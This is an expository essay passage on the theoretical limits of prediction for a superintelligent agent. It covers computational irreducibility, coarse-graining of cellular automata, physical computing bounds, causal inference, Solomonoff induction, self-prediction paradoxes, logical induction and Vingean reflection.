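Adding a time limit to Turing's argument shows that no shortcut works for every program. Suppose a program F could tell whether any program stops within t steps while using far fewer than t steps itself. Somebody could then write a program that runs F on its own code and does the opposite of what F predicts, all before step t, so F would be wrong about it. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give a precise version of this result, in which a universal machine, which can run any program, cannot be sped up by more than a slowly growing logarithmic factor.

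These theorems ignore constant factors, which matter a great deal in forecasting. An agent whose computer runs a thousand times faster than some process can predict it by simulating it step by step, even if no shortcut exists.

Most of the supposed limits on solving particular problems are conjectures. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of n yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list. Many scheduling and planning problems can be restated in this form. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The conjecture P ≠ NP implies that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. It was still unproven when Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96%.

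He had lowered that figure from 97% to 95% a few weeks earlier, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture that the time must grow exponentially with n. He raised it by a point after the two companies proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has had no practical effect on satisfiability so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could hold an input large enough to benefit. Still, any argument that a superintelligence could never compute some particular thing quickly probably relies on a conjecture, and AI systems have now overturned one that many computer scientists relied on.

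### Processes without shortcuts

With a formula, one can calculate an idealised planet's position after a million orbits without following each one. Pioneer Works' *Picture This* contrasts this with rule 30, a simple program that the physicist Stephen Wolfram began studying in the early 1980s.

Rule 30 is an elementary cellular automaton, a row of black or white cells with a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. Under rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if it and its right neighbour are both white, and the opposite of its left neighbour's colour otherwise. Starting from a single black cell, successive rows form a triangle whose right side looks random, and nobody has found a formula for it.

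Wolfram conjectured that most processes that look complex are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find their outcome with much less work than running them takes. Irreducibility is hard to define precisely. Suppose we call a process irreducible only if every program that predicts its outcome must pass through exactly the same states. Then a program that passes through slightly altered versions of those states would count as a shortcut, even though it saves no work.

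Zwirn and Delahaye's definition covers all programs that can compute the nth state of a process for any n. They call the process irreducible if every such program must, along the way, produce data from which one fixed procedure can quickly recover state 1, then state 2, and so on. "Quickly" means in much less time than an average step of the best simulation takes.

They then prove that an irreducible process has no shortcut. Any program M that computes its nth state can be turned into a step-by-step simulation by running the recovery procedure whenever M produces the data for an earlier state, and writing that state down. This adds hardly any time. No step-by-step simulation is more than a constant factor faster than the best one, so neither is M.

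Nobody has proved that any process of interest meets the definition. Zwirn and Delahaye leave the question open and list some candidates, but at least three of them fail. One is the sequence of powers of 2, because squaring 2 ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴ and skips nearly all the powers in between. Two others are the factorials and the prime numbers. Mathematicians know ways to calculate the nth term of either sequence without working through all the earlier ones.

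Rule 30 is a better candidate for a process with no shortcut. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), Wolfram invited solutions to three problems about the column of cells below the starting cell. The third, as Silicon UK reported it, is whether computing the column's nth cell requires "at least O(n) computational effort". All three were still open in October 2026, according to a hobbyists' site, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*. Even a proof that it does require this much effort would leave room for a large shortcut, because running the rule step by step to row n means updating about n² cells.

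Irreducibility also differs from chaos. The rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) is chaotic, yet it has an exact formula. If the starting value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). An agent can calculate the millionth step directly if it knows θ to about a million binary digits, so the obstacle is measuring θ that precisely. Rule 30 starts from a single black cell, which anyone can know exactly, so any obstacle to predicting its later states is computational.

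### When rough answers are enough

Forecasters rarely need every detail. As *Prediction* (2010) notes, the air in an office contains around 10²⁵ molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But the room's temperature is still easy to predict.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how far the 256 elementary automata can be coarse-grained. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and chose a projection, a rule that turns each block into a single coarse cell. They then looked for a second automaton that would govern the coarse cells. For any starting row, running the original for N steps and then projecting had to give exactly the same result as projecting first and running the second automaton for one step. If two rows that looked identical after projection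 ever led to coarse cells of different colours, they discarded that projection and tried another.

They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns. For this rule, they used blocks of three cells and coloured a coarse cell black only if all three cells in its block were black. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. Black regions shrink steadily from both ends, which allows a shortcut. A coarse cell is black after t steps exactly when the 2t + 1 coarse cells centred on it were all black at the start.

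This prediction about rule 146 is real but limited. In a random starting row, only one block in eight is entirely black, so the coarse picture soon turns almost completely white and gives no information about the patterns that make the rule interesting.

The result for rule 110 is even less informative. Rule 110 is universal, so with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it to a rule under which everything turns white at once. Their projection singles out the pattern white-black-white-black-white, which rule 110 never produces, and the coarse rule predicts that this pattern will not appear. In their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, they concede that this example might seem trivial and offer a better one, a universal automaton with 14 colours whose coarse version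 correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else.

They also coarse-grained rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is free. With blocks of two cells, the coarse version distinguishes empty road, flowing traffic and jams. A navigation service needs roughly this much detail and would gain little from tracking each car's position in a jam.

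Israeli and Goldenfeld failed to coarse-grain 16 rules, including rule 30. The method they used on rule 110 cannot work on rule 30, because every pattern has a predecessor under rule 30, so none is ever ruled out. They suspect that they failed for lack of computing power, and that nearly every automaton can be coarse-grained at a large enough scale. They had searched for two-colour coarse versions only up to blocks of four. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, reached blocks of seven on an ordinary laptop by abandoning each line of search as soon as it led to a contradiction. The older brute-force method would have needed more than 10²⁷ years at a thousand steps a second. Song and Grochow found 56 new coarse-grainings, all with blocks of five or six.

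Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducible systems can be predictable at a coarse level. This goes slightly too far under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, because rule 110 is still only a candidate for irreducibility. They did show that some facts about a system can be easy to predict even when the system is capable of any computation and its long-run behaviour is therefore undecidable. Whether those are the facts an agent cares about depends on the system and the agent's goal.

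### The physical ceiling

Physics limits computing. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid this. Jacob Bekenstein's 1981 bound limits storage in a sphere of radius R containing energy E to at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere of radius 10 cm, that is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The Earth's atmosphere has about 10⁴⁴ molecules, so no device of that size and mass could store even one bit about each of them.

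Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second if all its energy went into computing. A machine running at that rate since the Big Bang, about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, would have performed 2.4 × 10⁶⁸ operations, or roughly 2²²⁷. If testing one combination took a single operation, that would be enough to test every combination of 227 yes-or-no choices. Lloyd later estimated that the entire observable universe could have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations in that time, enough for 398 choices. Using the whole universe instead of a kilogram of matter would therefore let an exhaustive search cover only about 170 more choices.

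Nobody is close to building such machines, so these limits will not constrain an AI system any time soon. But they mean that a superintelligence facing a large search would have to find structure in the problem, as Song and Grochow did.

### What observation alone cannot decide

The agent is also short of data, and no amount of computation can fill some of the gaps. Suppose a navigation service records two variables for a district each morning. X is 1 if most drivers there use its app and 0 otherwise. Y is 1 if the streets jam and 0 otherwise. Each is 1 on half of all mornings, and the two agree 80% of the time. So both are 1 on 40% of mornings, both are 0 on another 40%, and each kind of mismatch occurs on 10%.

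The app may cause the jams. In that case X, whether drivers use the app, is like a fair coin toss, and Y, whether there is a jam, matches it with probability 0.8. Or drivers may open the app when they get stuck, in which case Y is the coin toss and X matches it with probability 0.8. Both accounts predict app use and a jam together on 40% of mornings, neither on 40%, and each alone on 10%. By Bayes' rule, each new observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Here that ratio is always 1, so even a billion mornings of records would not change the odds.

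The two accounts differ on what happens if the service intervenes. Suppose it gets most drivers to use the app on randomly chosen mornings, which sets X to 1. If the app causes jams, there will be a jam (Y = 1) with probability 0.8. If jams cause app use, the probability will be 0.5, as on any other morning. An intervention followed by a jam multiplies the odds in favour of "the app causes jams" by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and one followed by clear streets multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. About two dozen interventions would typically give odds of 100 to 1 for the right account. Each would still take a morning, however fast the agent thinks. A similar need for experiments may slow research on AI itself.

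Other explanations fit too, such as rain that both makes people open the app and clogs the streets. Even if we allow every possible explanation, the records still limit the answer. Mornings when X was already 1 and the streets jammed make up 40% of the total, and mornings when X was already 1 and the streets stayed clear make up 10%. Setting X to 1 would change nothing on these mornings. On the other half, the records do not show what would have happened if X had been set to 1. So the probability of a jam when the service sets X to 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and more records of the same kind cannot narrow that range.

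An ingenious observer can often do better by using other kinds of records. Minute-by-minute data might show whether drivers opened the app before the streets filled. If a fault shuts the app down on some mornings for reasons unconnected with traffic, comparing those mornings with others can substitute for an experiment. Baum-Snow's estimate of how highways affected city populations uses a similar substitute, because planners had laid out the routes largely for national defence. A superintelligence would probably be very good at spotting such opportunities. It would still have to assume that the fault, or the plan, was otherwise unrelated to the outcome, and it would need other knowledge of the world to support that assumption.

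### The ideal predictor

How much could a perfect reasoner learn from a given body of data? Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The probability of seeing a string of observations x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. To predict the next observation, the method compares the total weights of the programs that continue x in different ways.

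Suppose the world produces bits according to a computable law of probability that a program of K bits can describe. If the squared difference between Solomonoff's forecast and the true probability is added up over every step, the expected total is at most K ln 2 / 2. For a law that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is about 347 over an infinite future, so the forecasts must eventually come very close to the true probabilities. For a series of fair coin tosses, the method therefore learns to forecast 50%, which doesn't predict how any particular toss will land.

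No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, because it would have to know which programs will ever print x, and the halting problem rules out a general method for finding them. Brute-force approximations can cover only short programs. Even at one operation per program, testing every 227-bit program would take Lloyd's one-kilogram computer the age of the universe.

Given the navigation records, Solomonoff induction would soon forecast 80% agreement, but like any other observer, it could not tell from them whether the app causes jams or jams cause app use. The programs for these two hypotheses are equally long, apart from small differences that depend on the programming language, so a preference for simplicity does not favor either one.

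AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds actions. It weights every computable environment by simplicity in the same way. For each action, it calculates how much reward it would get in each environment if it then followed its best plan, and it takes the action with the highest weighted average. Since AIXI can act, it can run the experiment with the app, but it won't always choose to. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with a bad choice of programming language, AIXI may predict disaster from any departure from a fixed routine and so never try one. AIXI is also uncomputable, and unlike any real agent, it isn't part of the world it predicts.

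### Yudkowsky's alien message

The strongest case for how much a superior mind could do with little data is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), which is also the source of the remark about a webcam and general relativity. It imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. One night stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and over a month and a half they transmit about four million bits. The bits form a grid, something like a picture. Another grid arrives ten years later, and then another. By the fifth, people have worked out enough of an alien physics to predict almost exactly what they will see.

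Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein fell far short of using his data efficiently. He accepts that one bit of data cannot, on average, eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks people wrongly assume that this limit is close to what humans achieve. The arithmetic supports him. A single uncompressed webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels contains more than seven million bits. If the basic laws of physics can be written down in a few thousand bits, the number of bits alone does not rule out inferring them from a handful of images. Scientists have often been slow to find theories that their existing data already supported, and a better reasoner would presumably be quicker.

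His claim about the webcam is also more careful than it sounds. He writes that the superintelligence would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. It would need different data to find evidence for general relativity over Newton's theory. Near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions differ by about one part in a billion. Over a fall of one metre, that is roughly a nanometre, while one pixel covers about a millimetre. The frames would fit both theories equally well, so the superintelligence could choose between them only by its preference for simpler laws.

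The people in the story run into the same problem. After the first few years, they advance only when they get new observations. Years of work on the first grid leave them with two leading theories, and they can't decide between them by thinking longer. They can decide within the first 128 bits of the second grid. After the third grid, they have to make major revisions to the winning theory.

The story is also about laws, which are few and apply everywhere. To foresee the effects of its actions, an agent mostly needs particular facts, such as who lives on a street, what a council has promised its voters or how a new drug affects the liver. An apple would fall the same way whatever these facts were. Yudkowsky himself writes that a bit conveys nothing about a quantity it is not correlated with.

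A superior mind would gain most in choosing what to observe next. An agent that had thought of general relativity would know that raising a clock makes it run slightly faster, by about one part in 10¹⁶ for each metre, whereas Newton's theory predicts no difference. Comparing two precise enough clocks at different heights would decide between the theories, which no amount of webcam footage of falling apples could do, but someone would still have to build the clocks.

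## Can an agent predict a world that contains itself?

Even an agent with the clocks, the measurements and unlimited computing power would be part of the universe it was trying to predict, and so would its forecasts. Laplace's intellect does not have this difficulty because it watches the universe from outside.

### The lamp that does the opposite

Suppose that at noon a computer must display a forecast, "on" or "off", of a lamp's state one minute later. A sensor reads the display and sets the lamp to the opposite. If P is the forecast and A is the lamp's state, with 1 for on and 0 for off, the wiring makes A = 1 − P, while a correct forecast needs P = A. Both equations hold only when P = ½, but the lamp can only be on or off, so either forecast will be wrong.

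Anyone with a few electronic parts could build this lamp. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019), points out that such devices are physically possible even in a deterministic universe. The lamp needs no free will and behaves regularly. Suppose the computer displays "off" whenever it can't find a consistent answer. Someone in the next room who knows this can predict that the display will read "off" and the lamp will light. The computer can work that out too, but if it displayed the correct prediction, "on", the lamp would stay off.

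So a forecast can meet any two of these conditions, but not all three: it is finished before the lamp acts, it is correct, and it is available to the lamp. A computer can be right if it hides its forecast from the sensor, or if it waits until the lamp no longer has time to react, though a forecast made a microsecond ahead is of little use.

Izolda Takács traces the argument to two 1950 papers by the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper used Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal proof to argue that no predictor can foresee all of its own future states, even under classical physics. In the 1960s the British scientist Donald MacKay applied a similar idea to people. Suppose a scientist wrote a complete description of your brain, including what you will do next. If you came to believe it, your brain would change, and the description would be out of date. The scientist could instead write a description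 that would be true if you believed it, but then it would be false if you didn't. The scientist can still make a correct prediction by keeping it from you.

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argued that a person can be unpredictable even if nobody tells him the prediction. The person he describes is "contrapredictive", which means that he cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about any other difference between his options. This is common enough in card games and war. He knows what information the predictor has, so he works out what it implies and does something else. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false prediction or none at all.

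Scriven assumed that the subject has time to finish this calculation. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that predictor and subject cannot both have enough time. The predictor's calculation has to cover the subject's reasoning, which has to cover the predictor's calculation. Either could finish if the other were slower. Scriven's conclusion is also too strong as worded. In a deterministic world, a full description of both people does imply what the subject will do, and an outsider could derive it. But the predictor can't derive it while the subject is successfully doing the same.

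The argument also assumes that the subject knows everything relevant that the predictor knows, which is unlikely if the predictor is a superintelligence. But Scriven has a simpler strategy for the subject, which is to choose among n options with a good randomiser, such as a quantum device. This limits any predictor, however intelligent, to a success rate of 1/n, provided the subject can accept whichever option comes up.

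### Two devices that try to predict each other

The physicist David Wolpert turned this kind of paradox into theorems. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert 2007) covers any device that predicts, observes or remembers, and extends the results to control. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert 2017) gives a simpler version.

Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. In a history u, an inference device has a setup X(u), which includes the question it is working on, and gives a yes-or-no answer Y(u). Let Γ(u) be the fact to be inferred, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value Γ could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether Γ has that value. A setup guarantees a correct answer if the answer is correct in every history in U where the device has that setup.

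No device can infer everything, because none can infer its own answer. If a device is asked, "Will your answer to this question be no?", it will be wrong either way. "Yes" is wrong because its answer was not no, and "no" is wrong because its answer was no.

The proof makes no assumptions about physics, such as chaos or quantum mechanics, and it would hold even for a device that could solve the halting problem. It also holds if the device answers after the event, or if somebody types the true value into it beforehand. Adding more devices and an overseer to choose among them doesn't help, because the theorem then applies to the whole collection.

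Wolpert's other main theorem shows that if any setup of one device can occur with any setup of another, at most one of the two can be fully reliable about the other, however intelligent both are. Suppose Bob must answer "Is Alice answering yes?" and Alice must answer "Is Bob answering no?" Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

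"Fully reliable" here means never wrong in any possible history, and the limit becomes much weaker if we allow a few errors. Alice and Bob can both be right except when they get a clashing pair of questions like the one above, in which case exactly one of them is wrong. Wolpert constructs a case in which clashes are rare. If they make up 4% of occasions, each device can still be right at least about 98% of the time, whichever question it gets. With rarer clashes, both can get as close to perfect accuracy as you like, and he calls the theorem "barely true" in this setting.

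The limit is more serious if separate fair coin tosses decide which question each device gets. Half of all occasions are then clashes, and if Alice and Bob share the errors equally, each is right 75% of the time. The limit applies only to their questions about each other's answers, so the theorem doesn't prevent either of them from forecasting the weather.

Wolpert also rejects an older claim that a forecast can never take account of its own effects. Control engineers routinely account for such effects by calculating what each possible output would cause. A forecaster can likewise look for a forecast that will still be true after people hear it. Such a forecast exists for many human reactions, though not for the lamp.

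### An agent smaller than its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a more ordinary problem of size by contrasting two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Hutter's AIXI is an agent of this kind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect and is made of the same parts as the rest of it, so she has to fit her model of the world into a small piece of it.

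An agent with N bits of memory would need all N of them to record its own memory in full, leaving none for the rest of the world. It may still know exactly which rules it follows, because a program can contain its own source code by a standard programming trick. But it cannot contain a complete running copy of itself, since the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Simulating itself to find out what it will decide would also take at least as long as deciding. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* claims more generally that every universal predictor is "too slow" to predict its own actions.

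The size problem undermines the usual theory of learning. Most guarantees about Bayesian reasoning assume that the truth is among the reasoner's hypotheses. Emmy's hypotheses are all simplified models, because no complete description of her world fits in her head.

Emmy still has one useful guarantee. If a model starts with probability π, then her total forecasting loss, measured by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, never exceeds that model's loss by more than log(1/π). For a model that starts at one in a thousand, this is about ten bits over her whole life. So she will forecast nearly as well as the best simplified model she has. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that her probabilities may still be badly calibrated, her beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and she may misidentify what causes what. The last problem is particularly bad for an agent that has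 to choose actions, and the known guarantees about AIXI's actions, unlike the forecasting guarantee, assume that the truth is on the list.

Emmy faces a further problem if her world contains other agents who model her. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each try to predict the other by running a copy of the other's program will never finish. In game theory, the players avoid this by choosing each move with probability ⅓. Each can then model the other correctly, but the model gives only probabilities. Against an opponent who plays at random, a superintelligence would win a third of the rounds on average, the same as any other player.

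### Betting on unfinished calculations

An agent that doesn't have time to finish a calculation, including one about itself, can still have a sensible opinion about the result. Standard probability theory does not explain how, because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. The theory can therefore represent uncertainty about a coin toss but not about the 87,653rd digit of π, which can be calculated without observing anything.

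*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. Each statement becomes a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. A slow process proves theorems one by one in the background. The reasoner trades with computer programs, each of which must work out its trades for day n in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such program can make unlimited profits from it while risking only limited losses.

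Good forecasts follow from this condition. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents. If about one in ten of them is true, a trader who sold a share each day would gain 20 cents a day on average, without end. The price must therefore settle at about 10 cents, assuming no quick method predicts the digits better. Similarly, if someone can efficiently generate a list of programs that all halt, a logical inductor comes to assign a high probability to each new one halting, often long before anybody could run it to the end. This is consistent with Turing's proof that no method can decide whether every program halts, because the inductor only learns patterns in particular lists.

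*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a claim whose truth depends on the probability assigned to it. A friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think this claim is: "At 10 am tomorrow you will give this claim a probability below 80%." A logical inductor treats its probabilities as market prices for shares that pay $1 if a claim is true. If it priced this claim at 70 cents, the claim would be true, and buyers would make 30 cents a share. At 90 cents the claim would be false, and sellers would make 90 cents a share. Over a long series of such claims, traders push the price so close to 80 cents that tiny deviations determine whether each claim is true. About 80% of the claims come true, so the inductor's probabilities are accurate even though it can't predict which claims those will be.

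A logical inductor also learns what its own current probabilities are, and it trusts its later ones. If it learns that it will later put a statement above 70%, it moves to roughly 70% or more now. (The exact theorem gives it only a slightly blurred view of its later beliefs, since a perfectly sharp view would bring the paradox back.)

These guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is. The algorithm also wastes computing power and doesn't select which questions are worth thinking about. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is good evidence that self-reference alone doesn't prevent calibrated beliefs, but we can't use it to predict how well calibrated any actual AI system will be.

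### Can an agent work out its own prediction horizon?

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) claims that an agent cannot always compute how far ahead it can predict. The paper defines an agent's horizon as the longest time for which its forecast error stays below a tolerance δ, whatever the starting state. The main proposition is that no consistent reasoning system can compute this horizon for arbitrary deterministic environments with a positive Lyapunov exponent.

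The argument starts from the horizon formula for chaotic systems. For an agent with precision ε and some constant C, it puts the horizon at no more than

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/(Cε)).

Ganguly says the agent would have to check its error at every time t to find the exact horizon, and that this "relates to the halting problem". Ganguly also appeals to Gödel's theorem that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

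The proof doesn't work, because the paper's own bound guarantees that the check will end. The agent can check each time step in turn until it finds a starting state for which the error exceeds δ, which will happen by time T at the latest. If the system stays within a bounded region and the agent can compute the system's law, it only needs to test a fine enough grid of starting states. The only difficulty arises when the error exactly equals δ.

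Linking the proposition to the halting problem requires a way to turn any program into an environment whose horizon reveals whether the program halts. Ganguly does not give one. A broader claim can be proved this way, namely that no agent can determine the horizon in every environment. Suppose an environment runs some program p, stays perfectly predictable while p is running, and becomes chaotic if p halts. Its horizon is finite only if p halts, so an agent that could determine the horizon could also determine whether p halts. But the proposition covers only chaotic environments, and this one never becomes chaotic if p never halts.

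The appeal to Gödel has a similar gap. Ganguly asserts that some agent must face a true error bound it cannot prove, but does not construct an example. A bound on a weather model's error, for instance, is not a statement about the consistency of the agent's logic.

In practice, forecasters estimate their horizons by comparing old forecasts with what happened, not by proof. Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this for Pangu-Weather, and an agent can score its own forecasts in the same way. The estimate may be wrong if the world changes, but that is a problem of evidence and has little to do with undecidability.

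### Predicting the result of a chess game but not the moves

Predicting a more capable agent is a different problem from predicting oneself or an equal. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, states that in sufficiently complicated domains, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. The principle does not apply to noughts and crosses, because people already know how to play it perfectly.

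Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they had good reason to expect it to win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains how both can be true by imagining a second program, RandomBlue. Before each move, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's options, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is a reason to worry if Deep Blue makes it, because it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

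Deep Blue chooses its moves for their effect on the result. Many different games end in a win for Deep Blue, and it steers towards one of them whatever its opponent does. If you know the program's goal and how strong it is, you can predict that it will win without knowing which moves it will make.

Both parts of this have exceptions. According to *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, experts can see why most of the moves of AlphaZero, a later and much stronger program, were good candidates, though sometimes only after playing out a few variations. AlphaZero also lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish, so its results were not certain.

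*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof that people cannot predict the decisions of a superintelligence. If a person could predict them, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This is a contradiction, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

This proof works only if "predict" means predicting every decision, in time to use it, without help from a machine. A commenter on Arbital's page points out that a person could in principle work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its thinking. That person would predict the move correctly but would be no better at chess. Someone who ran a second copy of the program on the same inputs would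 also predict the move, without doing any of the calculations themselves.

Predicting some of an agent's decisions doesn't make you as smart as the agent. A club player can often see that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. The proof therefore supports Vinge's principle, that a less capable mind cannot, unaided, predict everything a more capable one will do. Yampolskiy accepts much of this, granting that statistical predictions can beat chance and that Deep Blue's developers could predict it would try to win.

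He nonetheless concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This does not follow, because an agent's choices can be unpredictable and still all stay within known limits. For example, the programmers of a chess engine can prove, without predicting any of its moves, that it will never make an illegal one, because the proof covers every move it could make. Perfect safety may still be impossible for other reasons, such as the difficulty of stating what counts as safe.

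### Approving a more capable successor

Vinge's principle would also apply to a superintelligence that wanted to improve itself or build something more capable. MIRI's *New report* (2015), an announcement of a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that the agent cannot foresee exactly what a smarter successor will do, so it has to judge the successor on more general grounds. This is called Vingean reflection. People do it all the time on a small scale. For example, someone walking through an unfamiliar city plans the route but not each step, and trusts their later self to avoid obstacles.

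*Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) again uses the example of Deep Blue, whose programmers looked at how it searched through possible games and concluded that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end. That was enough to justify running it. The usual theory of expected utility can't represent this judgement well, because it too assumes logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent that knew its successor's design would already know what the successor would do in every situation.

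Fallenstein and Soares reviewed work on agents that rely on formal proof. Suppose an agent acts only when its proof system shows that an action is good, and it wants to build a successor that uses the same system. To approve the successor, it would like to prove that whatever the system proves is true. But Löb proved in 1955 that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this for every statement would prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent agent can't justify trust in its successor this way.

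An agent can approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but then each generation has to be weaker than the last. Demski and Garrabrant describe the opposite danger, in which an agent that trusts its future self without good reason puts off a task forever, always confident that it will do it later. Logical inductors avoid both problems to some extent because they trust their later beliefs probabilistically, but they don't choose actions, so they are only part of a solution. MIRI concedes in its announcement that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs. They would probably test a successor and inspect its design, as Deep Blue's programmers did. This leaves some risk at each step, which could affect the speed of self-improvement.

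### Choosing without predicting the choice

A good reply to many of these puzzles is that an agent doesn't need to predict its own decision in order to make it. To calculate the value of an action, V(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), the agent needs the probability of each outcome given that action, but not the probability that it will take the action. If you are deciding whether to carry an umbrella, you compare getting wet with the nuisance of carrying it, and predicting which you will choose wouldn't help.

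The reply removes the paradox for a single decision, but it depends on "what follows from each option" being well defined. That is hard to define for an agent that is part of its own world model. Suppose Emmy can take $5 or $10 and already knows she will take the $5. The probability that she takes the $10 is then zero, so the probability of any outcome given that she takes it is 0/0, which is undefined.

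Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent relying on formal proof can choose the worse option. In their example, a program must choose between $5 and $10. It has access to its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would bring. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If S were provable, the program would find the proof and take the $5. The second half of S would then be true, because the program wouldn't take the $10, and in logic an if-then statement is true whenever its condition is false. So the program's proof system can prove that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable. Given enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

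One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns what happens. This usually helps, but it can mislead an agent that others can predict, because an action may turn out differently when others expect it. For example, a security guard who steals once, on an impulse nobody could have foreseen, may get away with it, but an interviewer who is a good judge of character won't hire a guard whose policy is to steal.

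Demski and Garrabrant take the banknote problem as a sign that something in ordinary decision-making still lacks a theory. People take the $10 without difficulty, and the two say they are not worried that machines will pick the wrong note. An engineer can avoid most of the trouble by treating the action as an intervention from outside, much as the navigation service did when it got drivers to use its app on randomly chosen mornings. This works as long as nothing else depends on a prediction of the agent's choice.

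The reply also covers only the choice the agent is making now. If the agent is deciding whether to start a ten-year project, the result depends on thousands of later choices, which it will make with knowledge it does not yet have. It has to forecast those choices or find some reason to trust them, and the more it expects to learn during the project, the less detail it can predict today.

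## What happens when people and markets react to the agent?

A ten-year project also depends on other people, who will notice what the agent is doing and change their own plans. In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why deliberate action often has consequences nobody anticipated. People act in ignorance, partly because they lack the time to find out more. They make errors, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so much that they ignore the action's other consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". Their values may demand an action whatever its effects. Finally, public predictions can change the course of events. Karl Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer. Merton argued that this prediction encouraged workers to organise, which slowed that process.

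A superintelligence would know more than people and make fewer errors, and whether it ignored side effects would depend on its goals. But people would probably take its predictions very seriously, so those predictions could greatly change events.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

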